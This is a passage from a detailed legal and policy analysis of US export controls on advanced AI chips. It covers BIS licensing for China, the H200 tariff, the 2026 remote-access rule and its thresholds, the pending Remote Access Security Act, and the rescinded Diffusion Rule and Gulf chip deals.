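BIS also caps volume, and it has described the cap in two ways. In the introduction to the rule, shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50 percent of the units shipped to US customers for use in the United States, and the law firm Pillsbury summarizes the cap the same way. The regulation compares total TPP instead of units. Both methods give the same limit for one chip with one specification. If US customers have received 800,000 H200s, for example, China can receive 400,000. The limits could differ if BIS let an applicant count two versions of a chip together. Suppose Nvidia had sold 100,000 standard H100s in the United States and wanted to send China only the slower plug-in cards, which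 have a TPP of 12,096. It could send 50,000 cards if BIS counted units, or about 65,400 if BIS counted TPP. The regulation prevails over the introduction, but its references to the "same" commodities suggest that BIS may want each version counted separately.

The comparison runs from the date the chip first shipped to US customers to the date of the application. An older product therefore already has a large allowance, which grows with every further US sale. Because the allowance is half of US sales, a new chip made only for China has none. This rules out the H20 strategy of designing a chip for the Chinese market, at least for chips above the 3A090 limits. BIS's summary of the rule also requires the chip to have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out, but this condition does not appear in the amended regulations. A suitable chip launched in the United States later in 2026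 might therefore qualify under the regulations despite failing the condition in the summary.

The conditions on the customer are harder to verify. The applicant must confirm that the chips are not for military, military-intelligence, nuclear, missile, or chemical or biological weapons uses, and that no party on the Entity List is involved or will get remote access. It must also describe the buyer's physical security and how the buyer screens its own customers. If the buyer intends to rent out the chips, the applicant must list any remote users located or headquartered in China, Russia, Iran, or five other places. The buyer needs BIS authorization to pass on model weights trained on the chips to an end user that the application did not disclose.

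Most of this information comes from the Chinese buyer. The American exporter collects and certifies it, and BIS has reserved the right to check it by any method it considers appropriate. But a data center in Shanghai can screen its customers as described on the day of the application and stop the following month. Model weights are even harder to check, because copying a file does not move the chips. The suspension of the Affiliates Rule creates another gap, because an unlisted subsidiary of a listed company is not currently subject to the Entity List. The subsidiary's involvement therefore does not automatically make the certification false, though BIS could still refuse the license on those facts.

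The testing condition is the firmest part of the policy because a third-party laboratory selects the samples and tests them. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States, be free of Chinese control, and have no financial interest in the deal beyond its fee. BIS can revoke a laboratory's qualification at any time, which suspends case-by-case review for the exporters using it until they find another. The test can reveal that a chip is faster than its paperwork states, but it does not restrict who uses the chip afterwards.

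### The 25 percent tariff

TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but the lenient review covers only exports from the United States. To qualify, a chip bound for Shanghai has to go through the United States first, which lets the US government collect money on it.

In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to approved Chinese customers and that the United States would receive 25 percent. On January 14, 2026, he signed a proclamation placing a 25 percent tariff on a narrow class of imported chips under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president restrict imports that threaten national security. The tariff covers two performance ranges. The first, which includes the H200, is a TPP of 14,000 to 17,500 with a memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes a second. The second is equally narrow and includes the MI325X. The H100's memory is too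 slow for either range, so it could apparently go to China under the same review policy without the tariff.

Chips for American data centers, research in the United States and several other domestic uses are exempt. Most of the shipments that are not exempt go to China.

Critics argue that this makes the tariff an export tax, which the Constitution forbids: "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." The Supreme Court has applied that clause strictly. In *United States v. IBM* (1996), it struck down a federal tax on insurance for exported goods, even though the same tax applied to other insurance. A second problem is that the Export Control Reform Act prohibits the government from charging a fee in connection with a license application.

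The government's answer is that the charge takes the form of an import tariff. Customs collects it when the chip enters the country, under a law about imports, and the importer owes it whether or not BIS ever grants a license. This defense is stronger than the one the administration had for its August 2025 arrangement, which involved no import to tax. Under that arrangement, Nvidia and AMD were to hand over 15 percent of their revenue from certain chips sold to China in return for licenses. But the government now requires the chips to enter the country for testing, taxes them on entry and exempts nearly everyone who keeps them there. A court that considered these measures together could well find a tax on exports. The companies paying the tariff have the clearest right to sue, though they also wanted the sales and need BIS's goodwill for the next license.

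### What Beijing has allowed in

A US license permits a sale to China, but Chinese authorities decide whether the chips may enter. Their early signals were mixed. In mid-January 2026, Reuters reported that Chinese customs officials had told their agents that H200s were not permitted, and that the government had warned technology companies against buying them unless necessary. Two weeks later, Reuters reported that Beijing had approved a first batch of several hundred thousand H200s, mostly for three large internet companies.

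Nvidia's account was more cautious. Its finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors in late February that Washington had approved small amounts of H200s for Chinese customers. She said Nvidia had not yet earned any revenue from them and did not know whether China would let any in. In March, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said the company had licenses for many Chinese customers, had received purchase orders and was restarting production.

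These statements don't necessarily conflict, because they describe different stages of a sale. Beijing can approve a purchase, the US can license it, and a buyer can place an order without any chips being delivered. An estimate of how much computing power reached China through legal sales should therefore count chips that cleared Chinese customs. Most of the large numbers in the news from early 2026 refer to earlier stages.

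### Three orders

Suppose an internet company in Shanghai orders 8,000 H200s. The chips fall under 3A090.a and China is in D:5, so Nvidia needs a license. The buyer is not on the Entity List and has no military business. If Nvidia ships from the United States and supplies the certifications, BIS reviews the application case by case. Assume that American customers have taken 800,000 H200s and Chinese customers 395,000. The cap for China is half the American figure, or 400,000, and the order would bring China's total to 403,000. Nvidia could cut the order to 5,000 or wait until it has sold another 6,000 chips in the United States. At an assumed customs value of $30,000 each, the tariff on 5,000 chips would be $37.5 million. If Nvidia shipped directly from Taiwan to avoid the tariff, BIS would review the application with a presumption of denial.

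Suppose the Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company orders 4,000 Blackwell B200s. The sale needs a license both because Malaysia is one of the five added countries and because the parent is headquartered in China. The second reason is decisive, because BIS presumes denial for such buyers. Switching to H200s would not help, because the case-by-case policy requires an end user in China or Macau. Moving the project to France would not help either, because the headquarters test also applies there. If the parent sold the subsidiary to a genuinely independent Malaysian owner, the headquarters test would no longer apply, but the chip seller would still need a license for Malaysia and would have to ask who was going to use the chips. The chip seller should be suspicious if the subsidiary changed hands shortly before the order and the old parent is still paying the bills.

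The same 4,000 B200s could go to the Malaysian subsidiary of an American cloud company without a license. The destination requirement does not apply because the ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States, and the exporter files the required report. The buyer also passes the headquarters test and is not on the Entity List. The exporter would need a license, however, if it knew that the cloud company would rent a significant volume of the computing power to Chinese companies. If the American company sells the data center to a Malaysian operator, even years later, it needs a license to hand over the servers because that is an in-country transfer, even though the servers do not move.

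## Renting computing power abroad to Chinese companies

Until November 19, 2026, a Chinese company that could not get a license to buy B200s for a data center in Malaysia could usually rent the same chips from a Malaysian company that owned them. In most cases, nobody needed a license for the rental. On that date, BIS added section 744.24 to the EAR to require a license for rentals above a certain volume.

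### Why renting was outside the controls

The EAR regulate the movement of items, but a rented chip stays in place while the customer sends data and instructions over a network and gets results back. BIS first considered this arrangement in a January 2009 advisory opinion, which Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) quotes. Under that opinion, the company that supplies the computing capacity "would not be the 'exporter'" when a user sends the resulting data abroad. A customer who used rented computers to produce a controlled design and then downloaded it in another country was the exporter.

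BIS extended this reasoning twice. In a 2011 opinion, it decided that cloud providers did not need export licenses for foreign IT staff who could see customers' controlled data. In a 2014 opinion, it decided that letting customers run software on a provider's servers, without downloading it, is not an export of that software. Latham & Watkins points out that these opinions answered particular questions about providers and were not meant as a full set of rules for the cloud. They also came years before BIS controlled any AI chip as such.

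The one exception came in May 2025, when BIS warned that an exporter might need a license if it knew that a cloud provider would use the chips to train models for Chinese military-intelligence or weapons purposes. Ordinary commercial rental remained free of the controls. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* concludes that the new rule narrows the old position considerably without fully overturning it. BIS requires a license for the chips used to provide the rental, but still does not treat the rental itself as an export.

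### What Chinese companies rented

The practice predates the latest chips. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* reports that the Chinese speech-recognition company iFlyTek rented access to Nvidia's A100s through cloud providers and other third parties.

The best-documented recent case is INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) cites a November 2025 Wall Street Journal report that the company was using about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center to train AI systems for finance and science. Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips elsewhere in Southeast Asia. Tencent agreed to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200 chips through a Japanese cloud provider. These arrangements were legal, and the companies had little reason to hide them.

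Tan says INF Tech's chips were enough to adapt an existing frontier model but "orders of magnitude" too few to train a new one. The second claim seems too strong for the training run of 10²⁶ operations in the earlier example. A B200 does about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so at 40 percent of that speed, INF Tech's 2,300 chips would need about a year and a half. To finish in 100 days, it would have needed about 12,900 chips, five to six times as many as it had. Tencent's 15,000 could finish in 86 days.

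### Section 744.24, clause by clause

The basic requirement applies to anyone who exports, reexports or transfers an advanced computing item with "knowledge" that it will go into a data center supplying a significant volume of computing power to companies from China, Macau or another D:5 country. It covers 3A090 chips (except high-bandwidth memory shipped separately), 4A090 computers, the matching .z items, and related software and technology.

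Under the EAR, a company has knowledge if it is aware that something is highly probable, and BIS can infer that awareness when the company ignores facts it has or deliberately avoids learning others. Suppose a server maker sells 10,000 chips to a Japanese operator that has publicly announced a contract with a Shanghai company for the same number. The server maker can't defend itself by saying it never asked about the end users. If the operator instead signs the contract a year after the sale, and the server maker had no sign that it was coming, the server maker has not broken this rule.

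The Bureau of Industry and Security describes the restricted service as "direct or indirect access" to computing power provided "to or for" such a company. The word "indirect" covers resale. If a Singapore firm rents 1,000 H100s and passes the access on to a customer in Beijing, that customer has indirect access. The word "for" seems to go further and would plausibly cover a Singapore firm that trains a model itself and delivers the finished weights to a Chinese client who never logs in.

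"Significant" means more than 12 million aggregate TPP. It isn't entirely clear whose access an operator has to add up, because BIS's introduction to the rule refers to access for "an entity" in one place and for "companies" in others. If ten unrelated Chinese customers each rent 100 H100s in the same building, each has access to about 1.6 million TPP, but together they have 15.8 million, which is over the threshold. Morrison Foerster singles out the threshold and the method of aggregation as subjects for public comment. Until BIS clarifies the method, a careful operator would add up the access of all such customers.

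The operator also has to add up access across "linked data centers", which are sites networked to pool resources, divide up work and keep copies of the same data, so that they run as a single facility. The definition includes digital links, so the buildings need not be close together, and satellites might qualify. It is less clear about partial links. Most cloud companies connect their sites for billing and backup, but it is doubtful whether that alone makes them a single facility. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing they provide to Chinese customers from the rest.

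The license requirement can also arise after delivery. An operator in Poland might buy 1,000 H100s for European customers and agree two years later to rent 800 of them to a company in Shenzhen. BIS treats that change of use as an in-country transfer, so the operator needs a license before making it. The duty falls on whoever has the chips at that point, including someone who took no part in the original sale, such as a bank that took over the servers when the operator went bankrupt.

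Section 744.24 has no *de minimis* level. Under the EAR's ordinary *de minimis* rule, a foreign-made product often falls outside US control if controlled American parts make up no more than a set share of its value, usually 25 percent. A $10 million prefabricated data center containing $2 million of American chips could therefore fall outside US control. Reexporters can't rely on that calculation for the uses covered by section 744.24, and the chips inside the product remain controlled.

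BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products an online shop displays or the videos in a social media feed, because it reasons that they do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption is commercially important because some of the largest Chinese renters are retailers and social media companies. It is also hard to police, because the same chips can rank videos and train a language model on the same day. If a social media company rented 10,000 H100s and declared all of them for recommendations, it would exceed the threshold by moving just 8 percent of them to a language model.

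Operators that were already providing such services before the rule came out have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license if they want to continue. An operator that does not get one will "face future export restrictions". BIS's introduction mentions the recommender exemption immediately after this duty and seems to apply it to existing services as well. The government generally allows itself up to 90 days to decide an application, so an operator that waited until December to apply could miss the deadline even if BIS eventually approved the application.

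The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviews these applications case by case. A Chinese-owned company in Malaysia therefore has a better chance of renting B200s than of buying them, since a purchase still faces a presumption of denial. BIS described the rule as "further aligning" remote access with physical shipment, but the two still have different review standards.

### What the threshold amounts to

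The H100 has a TPP of 15,824, so at most 758 of them fit within the threshold of 12,000,000. Operators normally install these chips in servers of eight. The 95th server brings the total to 760 chips and puts the operator over the threshold.

| Chip | TPP | Most chips within the threshold | Their combined memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,824 | 758 | 2,539 |
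| Nvidia H200 | 15,824 | 758 | 3,638 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,912 | 573 | 3,438 |
| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | about 333 | about 2,660 |
| Nvidia Rubin | about 140,000 | about 85 | about 1,870 |

Nvidia also sells Blackwell chips in racks of 72. Four racks stay within the threshold, but adding a fifth brings the total above it. At the B200's rating, INF Tech's 2,300 chips have a combined TPP of 82.8 million, almost seven times the threshold, and Tencent's 15,000 chips have 540 million, 45 times the threshold.

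BIS measures the threshold in TPP, so a customer cannot get more arithmetic within it by choosing newer chips. But memory bandwidth depends on the chip, and 758 H200s provide almost twice as much as 85 Rubins. The older chips may therefore better suit a Chinese company that wants to run trained models for its users.

At 40 percent of peak speed, a cluster at the threshold would take more than ten years to do a training run of 10²⁶ operations, but only 39 days to do one a hundredth that size. It could also serve a great many users, since its 758 H200s could hold 94 copies of a trillion-weight model if each copy takes up eight chips. The threshold therefore stops large training projects at a single site but leaves room for smaller models, fine-tuning and a fairly substantial online service.

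The threshold also doesn't account for how long a customer rents the chips. Renting 750 H100s for a year provides about 6.6 million chip-hours without exceeding it, while renting 800 for a week exceeds it but provides only 134,400. The threshold is unclear for shared pools of chips. If Chinese customers may draw on any of 5,000 H100s but never use more than 300 at once, an operator could count either number as their "access", and would need a license only if it counted all 5,000.

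### What an operator has to record

The Bureau of Industry and Security requires "robust due diligence" from data center operators, who must find out whether anyone in Macau or a D:5 country owns or controls a customer, even through other companies. This check is broader than the headquarters test that decides whether the operator needs a license, so the operator should record a 20 percent Chinese shareholder even though a stake of that size would not normally make the customer Chinese under the headquarters test.

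For each customer, a usable record would contain:

- the company's legal name, place of registration and actual head office;
- every layer of owners up to the ultimate parent, with percentages, documents and the date of the last check;
- the chips the customer can reach at each site, their combined TPP and any links between the sites;
- the intended use, particularly if the customer relies on the recommender exemption;
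- the company that pays the bills, and the accounts and locations from which people log in.

The first two items go out of date. If a Shenzhen company buys one of the operator's Singapore customers mid-contract, the operator then has a Chinese customer. It needs a contract that requires customers to report changes of ownership and lets it suspend the service. Latham & Watkins recommends adding such terms, along with screening by location and internet address, controls on user accounts, and audit logs.

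Chip sellers already collect some of this information for H200 sales to China under the January 2026 policy. According to Fenwick's *BIS Opens Door Increasing AI Chip Exports China*, they must verify that neither the buyer nor its cloud customers will let prohibited users access an algorithm trained on the chips. A seller that has collected this information for a data center in Shanghai could ask much the same questions about one in Osaka.

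Suppose a Malaysian operator has two sites in Johor and the following customers:

| Customer | Ultimate parent's headquarters | Site | B200s | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Hangzhou | Johor 1 | 200 | 7.20 million |
| B | Hong Kong | Johor 2 | 120 | 4.32 million |
| C | Singapore | Johor 2 | 160 | 5.76 million |

Based on these entries, the operator needs no license. Even if the two sites count as linked, A and B together have 11.52 million TPP, just below the threshold. But if payment records show that A's parent pays C's bills, and login records show the same engineers working in both accounts, C is probably a front for the company in Hangzhou. That company would then be using 12.96 million TPP, and Chinese customers would be using 17.28 million in total. If the sites are linked, the operator would be over the threshold whichever way BIS counts.

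A customer that splits its work between sites leaves different traces. INF Tech's 2,300 chips would fit within the threshold if it spread them over seven unconnected data centers, and Tencent's 15,000 would need 46. An operator might see several orders for about 330 B200s each, all starting in the same month, with identical software at each site. If the customer is training one model across the sites, heavy, regular traffic will also pass between them, because the chips must keep exchanging weight updates. That traffic is good evidence that the data centers are linked. A customer that only runs finished models doesn't need it, so it can split its work with much less risk of detection.

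The records are least useful when the customer rents from several unrelated operators, because each sees only its own modest contract and has no right to see the others' records. Tan also warns that shell companies can hide a customer's owners and that virtual private networks can disguise its location. Bank records and proof of ownership are therefore better evidence than internet addresses. The question of who really controls a customer also arose with Megaspeed, a data center company based in Singapore.

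### What the rule does not cover

The control generally does not cover data centers in the United States, although BIS's introduction applies it to data centers "wherever located". Section 744.24 requires a license only for an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer, and an American company that installs chips in Virginia does none of these. A company in Hangzhou can still rent 15,000 B200s there without a license under this section. Tan predicted that restricting only foreign data centers would push Chinese customers toward American ones. So far they have probably preferred third countries because the US government can collect intelligence more easily on its own territory.

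Section 744.24 also does not cover chips below the limits in 3A090, such as the H20. A Chinese company may therefore rent any number of H20s abroad, even though 5,068 of them have a combined TPP of just over 12,000,000.

Companies that sell answers from a model are harder to regulate. Suppose a Singapore company runs its own language model on 2,000 H100s and Chinese businesses pay for each response. The businesses are using the chips' computing power in one sense, but they can't choose what program the chips run. BIS says it is concerned with both the training and the running of advanced models, but in its 2014 opinion it did not treat using software on someone else's server as an export. If BIS counts this kind of service as indirect access, many ordinary software companies will need to trace their customers' parent companies.

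### The Remote Access Security Act

A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would amend ECRA so that BIS could require licenses for remote access as well as for exports, reexports and in-country transfers. It defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from a different location, if the Secretary of Commerce finds that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The item could be in an American data center, since the EAR already cover goods inside the United States.

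The definition includes access on a "purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent basis", so BIS could penalize carelessness that falls short of knowledge under section 744.24. In *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, Wise (2026) expects that cloud providers will need to verify customers and keep records of individual transactions.

The bill would not itself prohibit any rental. BIS would first have to write regulations specifying the items, the users and the policy for reviewing applications. The House bill's powers are broad enough to cover many things besides AI chips. The Senate version is more specific and mentions training models that could help with weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber operations or abusive surveillance.

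Chinese companies may still be able to get around the bill by renting chips through a US subsidiary. A company incorporated in the United States is normally not a "foreign person" under the EAR, even if its parent is Chinese. The bill's definition might therefore not apply if a Delaware subsidiary rented the chips and its American staff used them. It would apply more clearly if engineers in Shanghai logged in.

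The House passed an earlier version in September 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. Representative Mike Lawler introduced the present bill in April 2025, and Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden introduced a companion bill that December. The House passed Lawler's bill on January 12, 2026, by 369 votes to 22. Latham & Watkins reported in March that the legislation was waiting for the Senate Banking Committee. Unless both chambers pass the same text before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce the legislation.

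### Arguments for and against the rule

The first argument for section 744.24 is that it makes little sense to refuse a Chinese company 15,000 B200s and let it use the same 15,000 in Japan. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls remote access "a path of least resistance" for companies seeking to avoid the controls on physical chips. For training a model, renting chips provides nearly everything that owning them would. Possession still matters for some purposes. A drone can't depend on a data center in Osaka during a battle, and a government can cut off access to a rented chip more easily than to one in Shanghai.

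Supporters of cutting off these rentals also expect a bargaining advantage. An American offer to license H200s is worth less to Beijing if Chinese companies can rent Blackwell chips abroad, so ending the rentals would make the license more valuable. Tan also reports the counterargument that the United States can use this leverage only once, and that using it early encourages China to build its own chips sooner.

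Lost business is a real cost, but companies outside the United States bear much of it. Tencent's contract is worth $80,000 for each of its 15,000 chips, and Nvidia can sell those chips to other customers if it has any waiting. A Japanese or Malaysian operator that built a data center around one Chinese tenant may find it much harder to replace the income, especially since Chinese customers have reserved much of the new capacity in Southeast Asia for five to seven years. American cloud companies might gain, because Chinese customers can move to data centers in the United States. Case-by-case review and the recommender exemption reduce the losses somewhat, but the amount depends on how many licenses BIS grants, which is not yet known.

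Critics also fear that foreign operators will switch to Chinese chips to avoid the paperwork. Tan acknowledges that Chinese suppliers have few AI chips to export, so the immediate risk is small, but it could grow over the life of a data center. An operator choosing equipment in 2029 may be wary of American chips if an American rule once gave it 90 days to get a license for a contract it had signed legally. Beijing could also retaliate, as it did in 2025, when it restricted rare earth exports in response to the Affiliates Rule and high American tariffs. It controls 93 percent of the world's magnet manufacturing.

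The rule does not restrict data centers in the United States, which weakens the intelligence argument against it. That argument is that American agencies can use surveillance law to obtain information from American cloud providers about foreign customers abroad, so Chinese use of those providers may reveal what Chinese developers are doing. If the rule drives Chinese customers to data centers in the United States, American agencies will be able to learn more about them.

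BIS's legal authority is more contested. Senator McCormick argued that the Remote Access Security Act was needed because BIS "has no authority to require a license" when foreigners use American chips remotely. An operator challenging the new rule would certainly quote that. Tan, writing six months before the rule came out, thought BIS could already restrict foreign data centers by attaching conditions to chip exports. BIS has a stronger case for new shipments than for chips already abroad, since it has long required licenses based on what an exporter knows about the end use. A cloud company that bought its servers to rent out could argue that renting them to a Chinese customer does not change their use. The 90-day duty is the hardest part to defend, because it applies to services in which neither the chips nor the customer has changed. That may be why BIS threatens operators who miss the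 deadline with restrictions on future exports.

BIS also made what Morrison Foerster calls "significant but contestable" claims about the legality of earlier deployments. In its introduction, BIS writes that a license was already required to export advanced chips "for" companies headquartered in D:5 countries. On that reading, if an Indonesian operator bought servers specifically for a Shanghai tenant that had reserved all of them, BIS could argue that the seller had exported them for a Chinese company and needed a license under the headquarters test, even though the operator owned them.

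The operator would have good defenses. For more than fifteen years BIS had told cloud providers that supplying computing capacity was not an export, and members of Congress had been trying to pass a law restricting such rentals because they believed existing law allowed them. BIS's May 2026 guidance also let genuine data center operators keep using chips they had already installed, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*. But the guidance did not approve the original shipments, so it protects the operator better than the seller.

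Politics may have influenced what BIS wrote about the past. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported shortly before publication that the rule could help the department answer its critics. BIS's announcement also, unusually, stated that the rule had been written by, and at the direction of, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. BIS had either failed to enforce its rules against earlier rentals or, if those rentals were legal, left a large gap open for years. An operator with a Chinese tenant has a more immediate problem, because its license application must describe the existing service to the agency that may consider the original shipment a violation.

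## Supplying AI chips to allied and partner countries

The US government wants friendly countries to buy American chips, as long as Chinese companies don't get the chips or their computing power. Since January 2025 it has tried worldwide quotas, deals with individual governments and programs that promote American technology. The practical value of each approach depends on how much it changes BIS's licensing decisions.

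### The Diffusion Rule's quotas

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) designed its earlier chip controls to keep even small numbers of chips out of certain countries. In January 2025, its Diffusion Rule extended the controls to large numbers of chips going to any country. BIS argued that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries with no license requirement, and that some risk remained even with a vetted buyer in an allied country. But it also expected American developers to need big clusters abroad. The rule therefore required a license to send 3A090.a chips and computers containing them anywhere, but eased the requirement for most of the world.

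BIS gave the easiest terms to 18 destinations: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. It chose them because their governments had measures against diversion and their companies were likely to use advanced AI in ways that served shared security interests. A company with both its headquarters and its data center in this group could buy without a license if it signed a one-time certification. It had to promise not to put the chips to a prohibited use, pass them to companies from outside the group, or rent outsiders enough computing power to train the most advanced kind of model. BIS wrote this limit on rentals, which covered customers from most of the world, 22 months before section 744.24.

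The strict rules for China, the other D:5 countries and Macau did not change. Every other country faced limits on quantity, and *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026) puts the number of these countries at more than 120. A buyer there could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, if the exporter notified BIS. Larger orders needed a license and counted against a national allocation of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s, for 2025 to 2027. The Biden White House offered to double the allocation for governments that signed agreements aligning their policies with Washington's.

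A country that put its whole allocation of 50,000 H100s in one cluster could have done the training run of 10²⁶ operations in about 58 days. But all of a country's companies had to share the allocation, and the default was the same for Iceland as for India. The allocation was also a fixed amount of computing power, while leading developers were multiplying theirs every year. The whole three-year allocation would have come to about 5,600 of Nvidia's Rubin chips.

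### Trusted data centers

Companies could avoid the national quotas by becoming validated end users. BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) had opened this program to data centers three months earlier. Once BIS had vetted an operator, suppliers could ship to it without a separate license for each order.

The vetting was demanding. According to Export Compliance Daily (2024), the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State decided on applications together and could ask for a list of current and potential customers, unless the law barred the applicant from sharing it. Few cloud companies like to disclose such a list, but the government needed it to know who would use the data center it was approving.

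The Diffusion Rule split the authorization in two. Companies headquartered in the United States or one of the 18 favored destinations could get Universal status, which let them build in many countries under a single approval. They could place up to 25 percent of their total AI computing power outside the favored group, with no more than 7 percent in any one country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. A company with the equivalent of one million H100s could therefore have put 70,000 in Malaysia, more than Malaysia's default allocation.

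Companies from anywhere except Macau and the D:5 countries could seek national status for a data center in a particular country. According to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a company with this status received its own chip allocation, and its chips no longer counted against the country's. Each company's limit was set to rise to the equivalent of about 320,000 H100s by the end of 2027.

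In return, the operator had to meet conditions on ownership, staff, suppliers and cybersecurity, including FedRAMP High, the US government's standard for cloud systems that hold its most sensitive unclassified data. The company that owned the chips had to apply, but it often didn't control the building, the guards or the user accounts, so BIS could demand written assurances from the companies that did.

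### Why allies and companies objected

The list of 18 included ten European Union member states and left out the other 17, including Poland, Austria and Portugal. A German company could have bought chips freely for a site in Leipzig but would have needed a license, or validated status, for a site across the border in Wrocław, Poland. On the day the list was announced, the European Commission said that the EU should be able to buy American chips without limits, and that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States rather than a security risk.

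Nvidia and Oracle objected to the government deciding how many chips each country could have, and predicted that customers would turn to Chinese suppliers. The national allocation limited only companies that did not seek or obtain validated status, though some critics treated it as the most a country could ever get. BIS wanted the limit to be restrictive enough that companies would seek that status. The stronger objection was to the government's discretion over applications, since a Polish or Indian company could have spent a year preparing one and still have had no assurance that four American departments would approve it. BIS also declined to set allocations beyond 2027, although a data center can easily take two years to build and is meant to run for much longer.

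### What the rescission removed

The November 2026 rule removed most of this system from the regulations. According to Gayed, BIS deleted the worldwide license requirement, the exceptions for favored destinations and small orders, the controls on model weights, and the validated end user framework for data centers. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept a license exception for chip manufacturing. BIS also kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, which determines when a foreign-made chip is subject to US export controls.

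The status of validated end users is the least settled part. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* shows that the guidelines were still in the regulations on August 26, 2026, 15 months after BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule. Gayed, who writes an investment newsletter, lists the data center framework among the November deletions but does not say whether BIS revived the simpler version from 2024. A company planning a data center should check the amended section 748.15 and plan to apply for ordinary licenses unless a provision clearly covers its site.

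The old guidelines still help show what BIS considers a safe operator. In them, BIS asked for a credible plan or a proven record on physical security, cybersecurity, staff vetting, compliance with US export law, and respect for human rights. An applicant for an ordinary license would be wise to address the same points.

### The deals with the UAE and Saudi Arabia

In May 2025, the Trump administration dropped the Diffusion Rule and, the same week, announced large AI projects in the Gulf. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are both in group D:4, so exporting advanced chips to them had required a license since 2023, and many applications had been waiting. The administration negotiated with each government over how many chips the country could have and what it would give in return.

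The biggest project is a campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned electricity supply of five gigawatts, which the Emirati company G42 is building. Reuters reported that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies operating there. If all of them were B200s, they would total about 18 billion in total processing performance (TPP) a year, nearly 23 times what the Diffusion Rule allowed a country over three years.

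The approvals that followed were much smaller:

| Recipient | Number of chips | What the number measures |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft in the UAE, under Biden-era licenses | Equivalent of 21,500 A100s | Chips accumulated in the country |
| Microsoft in the UAE, September 2025 | Equivalent of 60,400 A100s | Further chips licensed |
| G42, November 2025 | Up to 35,000 GB300s or equivalent | Purchases authorized |
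| Humain (Saudi Arabia), November 2025 | Up to 35,000 GB300s or equivalent | Purchases authorized |

Microsoft published the first two figures in November 2025, and the Commerce Department announced the other two that month. Only the first describes chips already in place. The chips used as units also differ in performance. An A100 has a TPP of 4,992, and the Blackwell Ultra processor in a GB300 has about 60,000. If Microsoft converted by TPP, its 60,400 "A100s" would equal about 5,000 of the newer chips.

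If each GB300 counts as one processor, G42's 35,000 GB300s have a combined TPP of 2.1 billion, equivalent to about 133,000 H100s. That is more than two and a half times the Diffusion Rule's default allocation for the entire UAE, but less than half of what G42 could have bought by the end of 2027 if BIS had granted it national validated status. The deals were more generous than the rule's quotas, but the 2025 approvals did not exceed what its system for trusted companies could have allowed.

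They were also small compared with the plans. A GB300 needs roughly two kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, so 35,000 of them use about 70 megawatts. The first stage of the Abu Dhabi campus was to be 200 megawatts, and the full five gigawatts could power about 2.5 million of them. Humain, the Saudi government's AI company, had announced plans for several hundred thousand Nvidia chips over five years.

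The investment terms were unusual for export licensing. The UAE agreed to build or finance data centers in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the Emirates. It had already pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, and Saudi Arabia raised its pledge from $600 billion to nearly $1 trillion in November 2025. At most, these promises indirectly help keep chips away from China, because a government with that much money in the United States has more to lose from a scandal. But the money also gives Washington a reason to overlook a minor scandal.

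The UAE promised to align its national security regulations with US ones and to protect American technology from diversion. The Commerce Department made the two November approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but didn't publish them, so outsiders couldn't tell whether G42 was allowed to rent to Chinese companies at all. Since November 2026, section 744.24 has set a public limit of 12 million TPP, or about 200 GB300s at 60,000 TPP each. G42 would therefore need a further license to give Chinese companies access to more than about 0.6 percent of its 35,000 chips. Its existing license may well be stricter.

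If an operator broke such conditions, the first signs would probably be in its reports. The number of chips installed might fall short of the number delivered, or the customers might differ from those in the application. American companies operate most of the campus, which gives Washington a second source of information because they have their own records and reasons to obey the law. That protection is weakest for the chips that G42 and Humain own and run themselves.

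### The AI Exports Program and Pax Silica

The American AI Exports Program, which President Trump ordered created in July 2025, is meant to win customers before Chinese suppliers do. Groups of companies propose "full-stack" packages that combine chips, data center equipment, models, security measures and applications for a particular country or region. If the Commerce Department selects a package, the companies can get diplomatic support and help applying for federal loans, guarantees and other financing.

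The order also requires each package to comply with US export controls. A consortium selling 4,000 B200s to an Indonesian operator would still need a license, even if a federal loan financed the sale. Selection doesn't entitle the applicant to a license, but it might help in practice, because the Commerce Department runs both the program and BIS, and officials who have promoted a project will be reluctant to see it refused.

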